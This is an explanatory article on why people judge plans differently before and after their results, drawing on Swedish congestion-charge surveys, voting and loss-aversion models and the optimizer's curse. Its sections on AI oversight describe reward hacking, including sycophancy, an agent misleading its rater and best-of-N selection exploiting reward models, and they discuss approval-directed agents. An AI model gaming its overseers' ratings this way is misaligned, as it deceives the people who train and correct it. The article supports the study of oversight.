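# Gaps between approving a plan beforehand and endorsing its outcome afterward

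## Approval beforehand and endorsement afterward

People often judge a plan differently once they have lived with its results. In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial that charged drivers to cross the edge of its inner city, although about two thirds of the public opposed the charge. That September, 53% of valid votes in the city's referendum favoured keeping the charge, as the transport researcher Jonas Eliasson recounts in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014).

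Prior approval is a favourable judgment of a plan, based on its description and made before anyone carries it out. Later endorsement is a favourable judgment of what the plan brought about, made after the person has learned the results or lived with them. Economists and philosophers often call judgments before the event *ex ante* and judgments after it *ex post*. A person may give both prior approval and later endorsement, only the first, only the second, or neither.

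| | In favour of the results afterward | Against the results afterward |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of the plan beforehand | Lasting approval | Later regret |
| Against the plan beforehand | Later acceptance | Lasting opposition |

Stockholm is a case of later acceptance. Later regret is the reverse, as when a household buys a house based on the brochure and wishes a year later that it had not.

The bottom row of the table is harder to observe than the top one because people who oppose a plan usually stop it if they can, and then they normally never learn whether its results would have changed their minds. Stockholm's trial went ahead because the small Green party made it a condition of supporting the national government, and because the city held its referendum after the trial instead of before, an order Eliasson considers crucial.

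### What each mismatch costs an overseer

In writing on AI safety, an overseer is the person or system that judges an AI's plans or actions. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a difficult choice an overseer can face. Suppose an AI justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse it. Christiano said that a policy of always refusing would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

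If the overseer approves an accelerator design that turns out badly, they regret the approval later, and sometimes nobody can undo the harm. The overseer can also refuse a design whose results everyone would have welcomed, in which case a good accelerator never gets built. That loss leaves no trace, so an overseer can refuse too many designs for a long time without noticing.

An overseer has to weigh the risk of approving a bad plan against the risk of refusing a good one. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer would endorse a plan's results, *B* the benefit if so, and *H* the harm if not. Approving is better than refusing when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is larger than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm and benefit are equally large, *p* must be above 50%. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, *p* must be above 90%. But the overseer has to estimate *p* from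 the plan's description, and if descriptions systematically look better or worse than the results, the estimate will be too high or too low.

A move in the board game Go shows how far off judgments made before an outcome is known can be. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game looked to top players like a blunder. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. In *MONA*, a paper on training AI with forward-looking ratings, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that Go has an unambiguous winner, so the result settled whether the move was good. In most of life the goal is much vaguer, and a strategy that baffles people may be a good one that humans never discovered or one that merely scores well on a faulty measure. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to assume that the people overseeing an AI can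 tell which.

### Reward, human feedback and reward hacking

Human judgments enter AI systems mainly through training, and the most important method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the possible actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat flips the heater at random. Over many attempts it settles on heating the room when the room is cold. Because rewards arrive over many steps, the usual aim is to make the expected value of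 this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth taking if it makes later rewards possible.

A designer can write a formula for a warm room, but hardly for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses people's choices in place of the formula. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Then people compare its answers. In the usual arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, an annotator sees a question with two candidate answers and picks the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score *r* to any answer. The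 standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores therefore mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means that A should get about 73% of picks. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF made ChatGPT possible, but Lambert notes that it is now one part of a longer process. Developers also train models on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion.

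A reward stands in for something the designer cares about, and an agent may find ways to raise the reward without providing that thing. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. A thermostat whose reward depends on a sensor could in principle learn to warm the sensor and leave the room cold. A language model that learns from human ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear. Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which works only if the overseer can recognise the behaviour as bad.

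Reward hacking against a human rater resembles later regret, since the rater approves at first but would object on finding out what had happened. The two are not quite the same, because reward hacking is defined by what a designer would want with full understanding, while a person can live with the results of a plan for years without understanding them.

### Where overseers judge descriptions

Many ratings in RLHF are a form of prior approval. Lambert explains that in the standard setup, one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. An annotator who compares two plans for opening a restaurant can reward the one that seems more likely to work, but the reward does not reflect whether either restaurant would have survived its first year. This hardly matters for a poem or a joke, which the rater sees in full, but it matters for advice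 and plans, whose worth depends on what happens when somebody acts on them. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposed remedy, which is to show raters a simulated outcome before they rate, but argue against it for very capable systems.

Some AI products openly ask for approval beforehand. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode in which it can read a project but cannot edit anything until the user approves a written plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes plan mode along with others in which the user approves single actions or a second model reviews them. Anthropic's teaching material, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, recommends that engineers begin their sessions in plan mode because they can correct a plan before any code exists. If a reviewer first sees the work as a finished change to the code, reworking it is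 slow.

Some proposals would also rely on the same step for systems far more capable than their overseers. The system would only suggest plans, and people would accept or refuse each one before anyone acted on it. The appeal is that a reviewer who really knows what a plan will do does not need to know the system's goals.

The difficulty is knowing what the plan will do. It may include a long DNA sequence that supposedly codes for useful protein machinery, and a reviewer cannot confirm from the accompanying explanation that the sequence does this and nothing else. An ambitious plan is also unlikely to be a fixed list of steps. It may begin with building a laboratory and running experiments, and everything after that may depend on the results. Someone who approves such a plan has approved a first step and a way of choosing the rest, and still has to trust the judgment of the system that chooses.

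### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano proposed making the overseer's judgment part of how an AI chooses its actions. Most earlier work on AI safety assumed goal-directed machines, which select actions for their expected effect on some goal, and focused on how to give them acceptable goals. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes his alternative using a human overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's later *Abstract approval-direction* restates the proposal in terms of how good the human operator would consider the action "upon reflection".

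Hugh does not have to rate everything, because Arthur predicts what Hugh would say. In one version, Hugh occasionally enters a real rating, and Arthur learns from these examples. A reward model in RLHF also predicts human judgments, but it learns from the choices annotators actually made, while Arthur estimates what Hugh would say if he had hours to think about a single small decision, with assistants and powerful computers to help.

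Arthur also ranks each action by Hugh's rating of that action alone. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up future rewards, so it has a reason to act now in ways that raise later ratings, including by misleading the rater. Christiano argued that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgments this way. Farquhar and colleagues later turned a similar idea into a training method.

Christiano acknowledged that an ideal agent would sometimes do things whose consequences Hugh would approve of but could not foresee, and that Arthur will not do them. An approval-directed chess program, for example, plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better. In the terms of the table, the design excludes later acceptance, so it loses everything Hugh would have come to welcome against his first judgment. Christiano hoped to reduce this loss by improving the overseer step by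 step. Arthur could advise Hugh on his ratings, or oversee a more capable successor.

In return, Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. In the Arbital text, Arthur behaves lackadaisically if Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals superficially, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users and hide the problem from them. Reward hacking gives some reason to doubt that mistakes would do less damage. A superficial rater may well give the highest ratings to bad actions that look superb, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will find them.

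Christiano wrote that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he does not understand them. He proposed applying the same rule to Arthur's internal reasoning, so that Hugh would also approve of each step. Hugh would presumably not approve of a search for his own errors. But this may not remove the errors, because Hugh can misjudge a reasoning step as easily as an action, perhaps more easily. Christiano thought that probably the most important question to follow up was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

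Christiano's proposal lets Hugh use hindsight when rating actions, but one of Christiano's examples shows that this needs care. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever choice is in fact best and 0 to the other. Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives, accepting a 1% risk of disaster that a sensible driver would refuse.

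Christiano offers two corrections and suggests using both. Hugh can give the top rating to the action that was best *ex ante*, which in this case is staying put until Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Or he can scale the ratings to the stakes, with a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that fails and only a small deduction for needless caution. Suppose driving onto a failing bridge is rated 0, waiting at a sound one 0.995, and the right choice 1. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has one of just over 0.995, so Arthur waits.

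## Why the same person can judge a plan differently before and after

A driver who opposed a road charge in spring may support it in autumn for any of four reasons. She may have mispredicted the consequences, for example by expecting traffic to stay just as heavy. Her reference point, the state against which she measures gains and losses, may have shifted from a city without a charge to a city with one. Her tastes may have changed, so that she now cares more about quiet streets. Or her report may be distorted, meaning she feels the same about the charge but answers the question differently.

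| Source of the gap | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Mispredicted consequences | The forecasts she wrote down beforehand were wrong, and people who get accurate forecasts judge the plan differently before it starts |
| Moved reference point | Her forecasts were right, yet she opposed the charge before it began and opposes abolishing it now |
| Changed tastes | She trades money against time or quiet differently from before, even in choices that have nothing to do with the charge |
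| Distorted report | Her ratings change while her choices stay the same, or she now rates the old situation by a new standard |

A poll that asks only whether people support the charge, once before and once after, fits all four.

Medical researchers have studied distorted reports the most, because they ask patients to rate their own health before and after treatment. One distortion is recalibration, which *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* defines as a change in the respondent's internal standard of measurement. A survey study, *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, gives the example of a person who rates their chronic pain 7 out of 10. After having a kidney stone, which hurts much more, the person rates the same chronic pain 5, though it hasn't changed.

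Researchers can look for recalibration with the then-test. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, patients rated their health at the start of the study and again six months after brain tumour surgery. Right after the second rating, they re-rated their original condition, and a nurse stressed that they should judge it afresh rather than try to recall their old answer. The new rating of the original condition minus the old one measures recalibration. The rating of present health minus the new rating of the original condition gives a better estimate of real change. The person with chronic pain would presumably now rate the earlier pain 5 as well, so the whole drop of two points would be recalibration. But the then-test depends on memory, and someone who has come to like a road charge may remember the old traffic as worse than it was.

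Changes in taste have to be measured separately. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes studies in which patients repeatedly rate how important each area of life is to them. Even so, the categories overlap. *Response shifting* reviewed 14 interview-based studies. Ten reported signs of recalibration, and many patients had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. A patient who expects less may really feel less disappointed, in which case the rating is accurate and the reference point has moved.

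A gap can also arise when tastes stay fixed and everyone answers honestly. Three models show how, and each is simple enough to work through with small numbers.

### Voters who do not know whether they will gain

Most people may stand to gain from a reform and still vote it down, because they do not know that they are among the winners. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, made this argument about trade policy, but a vote among 100 people is enough to show how it works. Forty voters know that the reform would give them 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 would also gain 1 and 40 would lose 1, and none of the 60 knows which group they are in. Each of them therefore expects

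(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

All 60 uncertain voters vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. If a government introduces it anyway, 20 of the 60 discover that they have gained and join the original 40 supporters, giving the reform a majority of 60 to 40. Telling everyone beforehand that most people would gain would not have helped, because each uncertain voter would still have had a two-in-three chance of losing.

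In the full version of the model, the uncertainty comes from changing jobs. A tariff cut raises pay in one industry relative to another, and workers can move to the better-paid one. But each worker learns how much the move would cost only after paying for something like retraining.

The opposite mistake is possible too. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, rescaled here so that each loser loses 1, ten voters know that they will gain 4.50. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 4.50 and 70 will lose 1. Each of the 90 expects

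(20 × 4.50 − 70 × 1) / 90 ≈ 0.22

so all 100 vote yes, and then 70 of them find that they have lost. If there is a second vote, they repeal the reform by 70 to 30. Voters who refused a reform, by contrast, learn nothing from having refused it, so in a second vote they refuse it again. Over time, a society run this way repeals the reforms it regrets and never tries the ones it would have come to like.

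Fernandez and Rodrik call this a status quo bias, though nobody in their model prefers the present state of affairs for its own sake, as the term usually implies. The voters are rational, care only about the average amount they can expect, and know exactly how many people will win and lose. The model assumes that strong feelings count for no more than weak ones, as in a majority vote. If winners could cheaply pay or lobby for what they want, every reform whose gains exceeded its losses would pass.

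A majority can also regret a reform that does more good than harm. In the second example, 30 people gain a total of 135 and 70 people lose a total of 70, so the repeal eliminates a net gain of 65.

The model allows reversals in both directions, but later acceptance can be seen only if somebody carries out a reform that the majority opposed, as happened in Stockholm. Authoritarian governments have sometimes done this, and Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade liberalisation in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. They write that in South Korea, Chile and Turkey, radical reforms had little support at first but later became popular, and business became the staunchest defender of policies it had opposed. The model fits this history, but so would several other explanations, including that people simply got used to the reforms. These cases are also the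 best-known successes, so reforms that collapsed would not be among them.

Potter (2018), in *What Drives Opposition to Economic Reforms?*, used a better comparison. In the 1990s the Indian government privatised some state-owned enterprises and not others, and it was unclear beforehand which ones it would choose. Once privatisation had begun, the incumbent party's share of the vote fell in constituencies whose enterprise the government left alone and rose in those whose enterprise it privatised. The government had sold only minority stakes, with little effect on jobs or wages.

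This looks like a fear that experience removes. It is weaker evidence for the model's arithmetic, in which voters correctly estimate how many people will lose. Indian voters may have overestimated the damage everywhere, which would be an ordinary misprediction. The government also chose enterprises based on their finances, so the two groups of constituencies may have differed in other ways.

Ciccone's 2004 reply, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, found that in Fernandez and Rodrik's own trade model, uncertainty can help a reform pass and then last. Workers who are unsure of their costs may support the reform because they can stay where they are if moving turns out to be expensive. Some of them then pay to retrain and change industry. By the second vote, they can't recover that money whatever happens, and they work in the industry that gains from the reform, so they vote to keep it. If they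 had fully known the costs at the start, the same people would have voted no.

Ciccone also considers voters who all know equally little. If none of the 100 voters in the first example knew who would win, each would expect a gain of (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.20, and the reform would pass unanimously. Ignorance defeated the reform in the first example only because 40 voters were sure to win, which left the other 60 with worse odds.

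### A driver who counts losses double

Suppose a city charges drivers 1 euro, and the lighter traffic saves a driver time that she values at 1.50 euros. By plain arithmetic she is 0.50 euros better off. But many people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. If she counts losses double, the charge looks like this to her before it starts:

1.50 − 2 × 1 = −0.50

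She opposes it. A year later she is used to both the payment and the faster trip, and the city proposes to abolish the charge. She would get 1 euro back and lose the time she has been saving:

1 − 2 × 1.50 = −2

She opposes this as well, and more strongly. Her time is worth the same to her throughout, and she predicted the effect on traffic correctly, so only her reference point has changed. Tversky and Kahneman's *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991) proposed a general theory of such choices to explain experiments in which people's preferences often reversed when their reference point changed.

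With a charge of 1 euro, a driver like this prefers whatever she already has if the time saved is worth between 0.50 and 2 euros to her. Within that range, the charge leaves her worse off if the time is worth less than 1 euro. If it is worth 0.60, for example, she loses 0.40 on every trip, but she would still value abolishing the charge at 1 − 2 × 0.60 = −0.20 because she counts the lost time double. Her later acceptance is therefore poor evidence that the charge did her any good. If the time is worth more than 2 euros, she supports the charge both before and after. Loss aversion alone can produce later acceptance but never later regret, provided that her forecasts are right.

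Counting losses double is a fair reading of the research. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains on average. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports lower figures from two other reviews, 1.31 from a review of 17 studies of lotteries with money prizes and 1.49 to 1.73 from a review of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. The driver in the example opposes the charge beforehand only if she weighs losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains, so at 1.31 she would support it from the start.

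The result also depends on her weighing the money and the time separately. If she treated the charge as a single package worth 0.50 euros, there would be no loss to count double. Alesina and Passarelli (2019), in *Loss Aversion in Politics*, make the same assumption in a model of elections, where voters compare each policy's costs and benefits with the status quo. They argue that this assumption suits policies such as taxes that pay for public services. In their model, once a new policy is in place, some voters who had wanted less of it come to prefer it as it stands, so undoing it would take more than the bare majority that passed it.

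Age also matters in their model. The extra pain of a loss lasts for one period, the time it takes for the new situation to become the reference point, while the benefits continue. The driver gains 0.50 euros per trip in every period, but the extra weight she puts on the payment is equivalent to losing 1 euro per trip in the first period only. If she looks two periods ahead, she is indifferent. If she looks further, she supports the charge before it starts. Alesina and Passarelli conclude that young voters should be more open to reform than old ones because they have longer to enjoy the results.

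A driver with many years of commuting ahead of her should therefore approve of the charge, unless she fails to foresee how quickly she will get used to it. Alesina and Passarelli included this failure, known as projection bias, in an earlier version of their paper. People with this bias overestimate how much their future feelings will resemble their present ones. Misprediction is then again part of the explanation, because she may correctly predict the charge's effect on traffic but not how she will feel about it.

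Loss aversion and uncertainty about who will gain, as described by Fernandez and Rodrik, can both lead people to accept a policy they first opposed. If uncertainty is the cause, telling voters beforehand how the policy will affect them should close the gap between their earlier and later judgments, and those who lose should stay opposed. If loss aversion is the cause, telling them should make little difference, and even some people who lose slightly should come to defend the policy. Surveys taken before and after road charges begin could be used to test these predictions.

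### Choosing the plan with the highest score

Someone who picks the best-looking of several plans is likely to be disappointed even if they judge every plan without bias. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Suppose an overseer reads the descriptions of ten plans and gives each an approval score equal to the plan's true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so the overseer is neither too generous nor too harsh overall.

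Because the variances of the true value and the error add, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scored plan has an average score of 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is error, and the winning plan is worth only about 1.09.

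| Number of plans | Average score of the best-scored plan | Average true value of that plan | Average true value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing the plan with the highest score leads to systematic disappointment even when the scores are unbiased. An unbiased overseer's errors cancel out across all plans of a given true value, but the overseer knows only the scores, and the plan with the top score is more likely than the others to owe part of it to an error in its favor. With more plans to choose from, the top score tends to be higher, and half of the increase is error, so the shortfall grows from 1.09 with ten plans to 2.29 with a thousand.

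A plan can fall short of its score and still be a good choice. The table also shows that the overseer gets a better plan by choosing from a larger set. A post on a statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), argues that the decisions are fine but the estimates of their results are too optimistic. In the example with ten plans, the winner falls short of its score 10 times out of 11, but it is worse than an average plan only once in 11. With 100 plans, it falls short 100 times out of 101 and is worse than average once in 101.

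Whether a disappointed overseer regrets approving a plan depends on what they gave up to carry it out. Suppose every plan requires giving up something worth 1.50 on the same scale. The highest-scoring of ten plans has an average score of 2.18, which is above 1.50, but its average value is only 1.09. An overseer who takes the scores at face value will often approve such a plan and later wish they had not.

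In the model, a plan that looks bad is usually less bad than it looks. One with a score of −2, for example, is worth −1 on average. Since nobody carries out such a plan, people see only the disappointments from the plans they approved.

In Smith and Winkler's example, three plans are all worth zero, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score then averages 0.85, all of it error. Disappointment is greatest in cases like this, when the plans are equally good and the choice hardly matters. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because a clearly better plan can score highest without luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper, replaced their original figures for unequal plans with larger ones. When each plan is worth one standard deviation more than the next, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the best plan scores highest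 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07 and the best plan scores highest 98% of the time.

The same mathematics may partly explain why public works usually run over budget. Some researchers have argued that such a persistent bias must come from promoters who misrepresent their projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, tested whether selection could produce the bias even when forecasts were honest. They took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, and added random errors to create forecasts. Then they chose the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, costs ran over and benefits fell short by about 15% on average. At 0.5, the figure was around 30%.

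The average overruns in 21 real studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so honest errors could account for many of them. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that this does not rule out deception. They also found that a stricter threshold makes the bias larger, since a project then needs more luck to pass. Even so, the chosen projects were much better on average than projects picked at random.

Auctions have a version of the problem called the winner's curse. The highest bidder for an oil lease tends to be the one who most overestimated the oil. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of such cases, in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the winning bid averaged $10.01. The paper adds that when bidders have different biases, the winner is also likely to be biased. Likewise, if some plans' descriptions are more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to the plans' value, the top-scored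 plan will probably be one of the persuasive ones, and the shortfall should be larger than in the table.

Smith and Winkler propose a remedy: treat each score as uncertain evidence and combine it with what one knew about such plans beforehand. In the example, the overseer would cut every score in half, which gives the right expectations but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one plan has a score of 2 with the usual error, and another has a score of 1.5 with an error half as large. The correct adjustment multiplies the first score by 0.5 and the second by 0.8, giving 1.0 and 1.2, so the plan with the lower score has the higher expected value. To make the adjustment, the overseer needs to know how much plans of this kind really differ and how large the errors are, and may know neither for a new kind of plan.

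In the normal model, choosing from more plans always raises the true value of the winner, but this depends on errors being equally large for good and bad plans. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines language models that generate many answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. It finds that generating more answers can make the result worse when the scores of wrong answers vary widely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes a threshold beyond which further selection lowers the true reward while the score keeps rising.

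## Public opinion before and after congestion charges began

Before the 2002 election, the leader of Stockholm's Social Democrats promised no road tolls in the coming term. The party won but then accepted the congestion charge trial that the Greens demanded, and the broken promise made the charge even more unpopular. Eliasson reports that before the trial 39% of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3% were positive. Opponents called for a referendum because they were confident of winning it. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, since people who opposed the charge could then vote against it and still vote for the party.

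The Stockholm trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid 1 to 2 euros each time they entered or left the inner city, up to 6 euros a day. In *The Stockholm congestion charges*, Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) compare traffic across the inner-city boundary with the same months of 2005. Traffic was 28% lower in January, when drivers seem to have overreacted, and 20% to 22% lower from March to June. Eliasson puts the reduction at about 22% once traffic settled, and the fall in congestion at 30% to 50%.

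Stockholmers voted in September, some weeks after the charge had stopped, and a small majority wanted it back. The centre-right parties, which had opposed the charge, won the elections on the same day, but they had promised to respect the referendum result. They brought the charge back in August 2007 and set aside the revenue for a new motorway bypass. In 2013 they agreed to raise it, and the opposition complained only that they had not done enough and had acted too late.

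### Reconciling the Stockholm figures

Published figures for support just before the trial range from 30% to 43%, mainly because researchers asked different people different questions. Eliasson used six surveys of how people would vote in a referendum on the charge.

| Survey | Area | Yes, among all respondents | Yes, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Stockholm county | 38% | 43% |
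| 2005, just before the trial | Stockholm county | 30% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | Stockholm county | 49% | 53% |
| December 2007 | City of Stockholm | 52% | 65% |
| 2010 | City of Stockholm | 50% | 67% |
| 2011 | Urban core of the county | 57% | 68% |

The often quoted 30% counts undecided people as not in favour. Börjesson and colleagues give 36% for "Stockholm citizens" just before the trial. If that means city residents, the figure fits Eliasson's 34% for the county, because he found support about three points higher in the city. The 43% in Hårsman and Quigley's *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* (2010) measures support for holding the trial, which a person could favour without wanting a permanent charge.

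Börjesson and colleagues report that 53% of city voters favoured the charge in the referendum, excluding blank votes, and Hårsman and Quigley report 52%. About half of the surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and including those gives a majority against the charge. But only municipalities whose governing parties opposed the charge held these votes, and they worded the question differently.

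The size of the increase in support also depends on the starting year. By April 2006, support was 19 points higher than in 2005 but only 10 points higher than in 2004. Part of the increase during the trial was a recovery from the low that support had reached during a bitter debate.

Support grew less between April 2006 and December 2007 than the last column suggests. The yes share among all respondents rose only from 49% to 52%, while the no share fell from 43% to 28% and the undecided share rose from 8% to 19%. Many opponents seem to have stopped caring about the charge, which is a weaker form of acceptance than coming to like it.

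### Who changed their minds, and who noticed

The most common explanation is that drivers underestimated how well the charge would work. Eliasson tested this by grouping respondents by how much they thought the charge reduced congestion. Support rose in every group. Among people who thought the charge had some benefits, support rose from a low of 35% to a peak of 77%, and among people who thought it had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

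Beliefs about the charge's effects changed much less than support for it. They became somewhat more favourable when the trial began and stayed level in 2007. By 2010 and 2011 they had returned to roughly their 2004 level, but support had not fallen back. Eliasson acknowledges that people may have come to mean something different by "some benefits", but this would hardly explain why support rose among those who saw no benefit.

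Support rose from 15% to 53% even among car owners who often paid the charge, so the change did not depend on gaining from it. If uncertainty about who would gain had been the only obstacle, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, the heaviest payers should mostly have stayed opposed. However, the comparison is weakened because the frequent payers of 2011 were not the same people as those who expected to pay often in 2005. Some drivers had given up the trip, and those who remained probably valued the faster journey most. Still, support also rose among people without a car.

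Many people did not remember changing their minds. In the spring of 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive that year. When researchers asked a new sample about the same period in late 2007, only 13% said so, although the yes vote had grown by 19 points. Eliasson concludes that more than half of those who had become more positive said they had not changed their opinion. This is often misreported as more than half of all residents. Because the surveys used separate samples, the comparison cannot show which individuals forgot.

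During the trial, people were more aware that their attitudes had changed. *Development public attitudes towards Stockholm congestion trial* reports that almost half of respondents in a county-wide survey said their attitude had changed, mostly for the better. People seem to have forgotten this change within about a year and a half, so asking them afterwards whether they changed their minds is a poor substitute for surveying them beforehand.

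People also failed to notice how much their own driving had changed. Private car trips across the line fell by about 30%, but the reductions respondents reported add up to only 5% to 10%. A standard traffic model was much more accurate. Before the trial, it predicted that all traffic during charging hours would fall by 16%, and the actual fall was 20%, according to Eliasson's comparison of forecast and outcome.

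Researchers disagree about what caused the shift. In a 2010 study of Stockholm, Schuitema, Steg and Forward credited the benefits that residents experienced. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a later study of Bergen in Norway, reports their finding that people who expected higher travel costs were less favourable before the trial, but that perceived costs were no longer related to acceptance once it had begun. This fits the idea that the charge was less of a burden than people had feared, but it would also fit a change in reference point, after which the payment no longer felt like a loss.

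Eliasson accepts that fear played some part. Residents had expected crowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, but life went on more or less as usual. He doubts that this could explain such a large and lasting rise in support, especially among people whom the charge barely affected. He prefers an explanation from social psychology, that most people have no settled opinion on how to ration road space, so they borrow one from a more familiar subject. During the debate, people associated the charge with taxes, freedom to travel and a broken promise. After the referendum, and once the money was going to a motorway, they saw it more as an ordinary traffic measure.

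### Gothenburg and the case for status quo bias

Researchers were able to test these explanations in Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, which introduced a congestion charge in January 2013, mainly to pay for a package of transport projects. They sent a postal questionnaire to a random sample of adults in November 2012 and to a new random sample in November 2013. They received 1,582 replies to the first and 1,426 to the second, a response rate of about 40% each time. Both questionnaires asked how people would vote in a referendum on the charge and the projects it paid for. Among respondents who had decided, support rose from 33% to 50%.

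Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, used the two surveys to divide this rise among several possible causes:

- benefits and costs that differed from what people had expected
- the use of the revenue for particular projects
- a change in which other issues people associated with the charge
- a change in people's broader views on the environment, equity, taxation and pricing

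They concluded that the main cause was status quo bias, which was not among the listed factors. Some of those factors also contributed, but none of the rise in support came from benefits being larger than expected.

Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, show how to reach such a conclusion from the Gothenburg replies. The questionnaire asked how far people agreed with statements mainly about other subjects, such as that taxes are too high or that it is reasonable for air tickets to cost more at peak times. From the answers, Hess and Börjesson derived four underlying attitudes, towards the environment, taxation, equality and pricing. Their statistical model scores each respondent by combining these attitudes with how often that person would pay the charge. Four cut-off points divide the scores into the five possible answers, from "certainly no"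 to "certainly yes".

All four cut-offs fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the same score now went with a more favourable answer. The scores themselves changed little, whereas they would have risen if people had come to support the charge because they cared more about the environment. The weight of the environmental attitude in the score also changed little, though it would have grown if people had begun to see the charge as an environmental measure.

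A hypothetical resident whose attitudes and travel don't change, and whose score is 0 in both years, illustrates the size of the shift. Under Hess and Börjesson's estimates, this person's probability of answering yes rises from about 29% in 2012 to 43% in 2013, while the probability of answering no falls from 50% to 33%.

This evidence counts against Eliasson's earlier explanation for Stockholm, at least as applied to Gothenburg, where people associated the charge with much the same values before and after. It is weaker evidence for status quo bias. Hess and Börjesson use this bias to explain a shift in opinion that the measured attitudes and interests do not account for, but the model does not measure attachment to the status quo. Calmer news coverage, or a feeling that the matter was settled, could also have made the whole city more favourable.

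For *The road to acceptance*, Schuitema, Jakobsson Bergstad and colleagues (2016) surveyed a panel of 4,738 people in Gothenburg twice before the charge began and once after. Attitudes again improved. Respondents also found the system easier to use than they had expected and experienced fewer bad consequences. But the best predictor of whose attitudes would change was people's beliefs, measured before the charge began, about whether it fit their values. Schuitema and colleagues call these value-expressive beliefs.

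In the two Gothenburg studies, the panel's finding about bad consequences does not contradict Börjesson and colleagues' finding about benefits, because benefits can match expectations while the nuisance turns out smaller than people feared. In both studies, practical effects are a secondary cause. The panel makes it unlikely that the rise merely reflects different people answering the second time.

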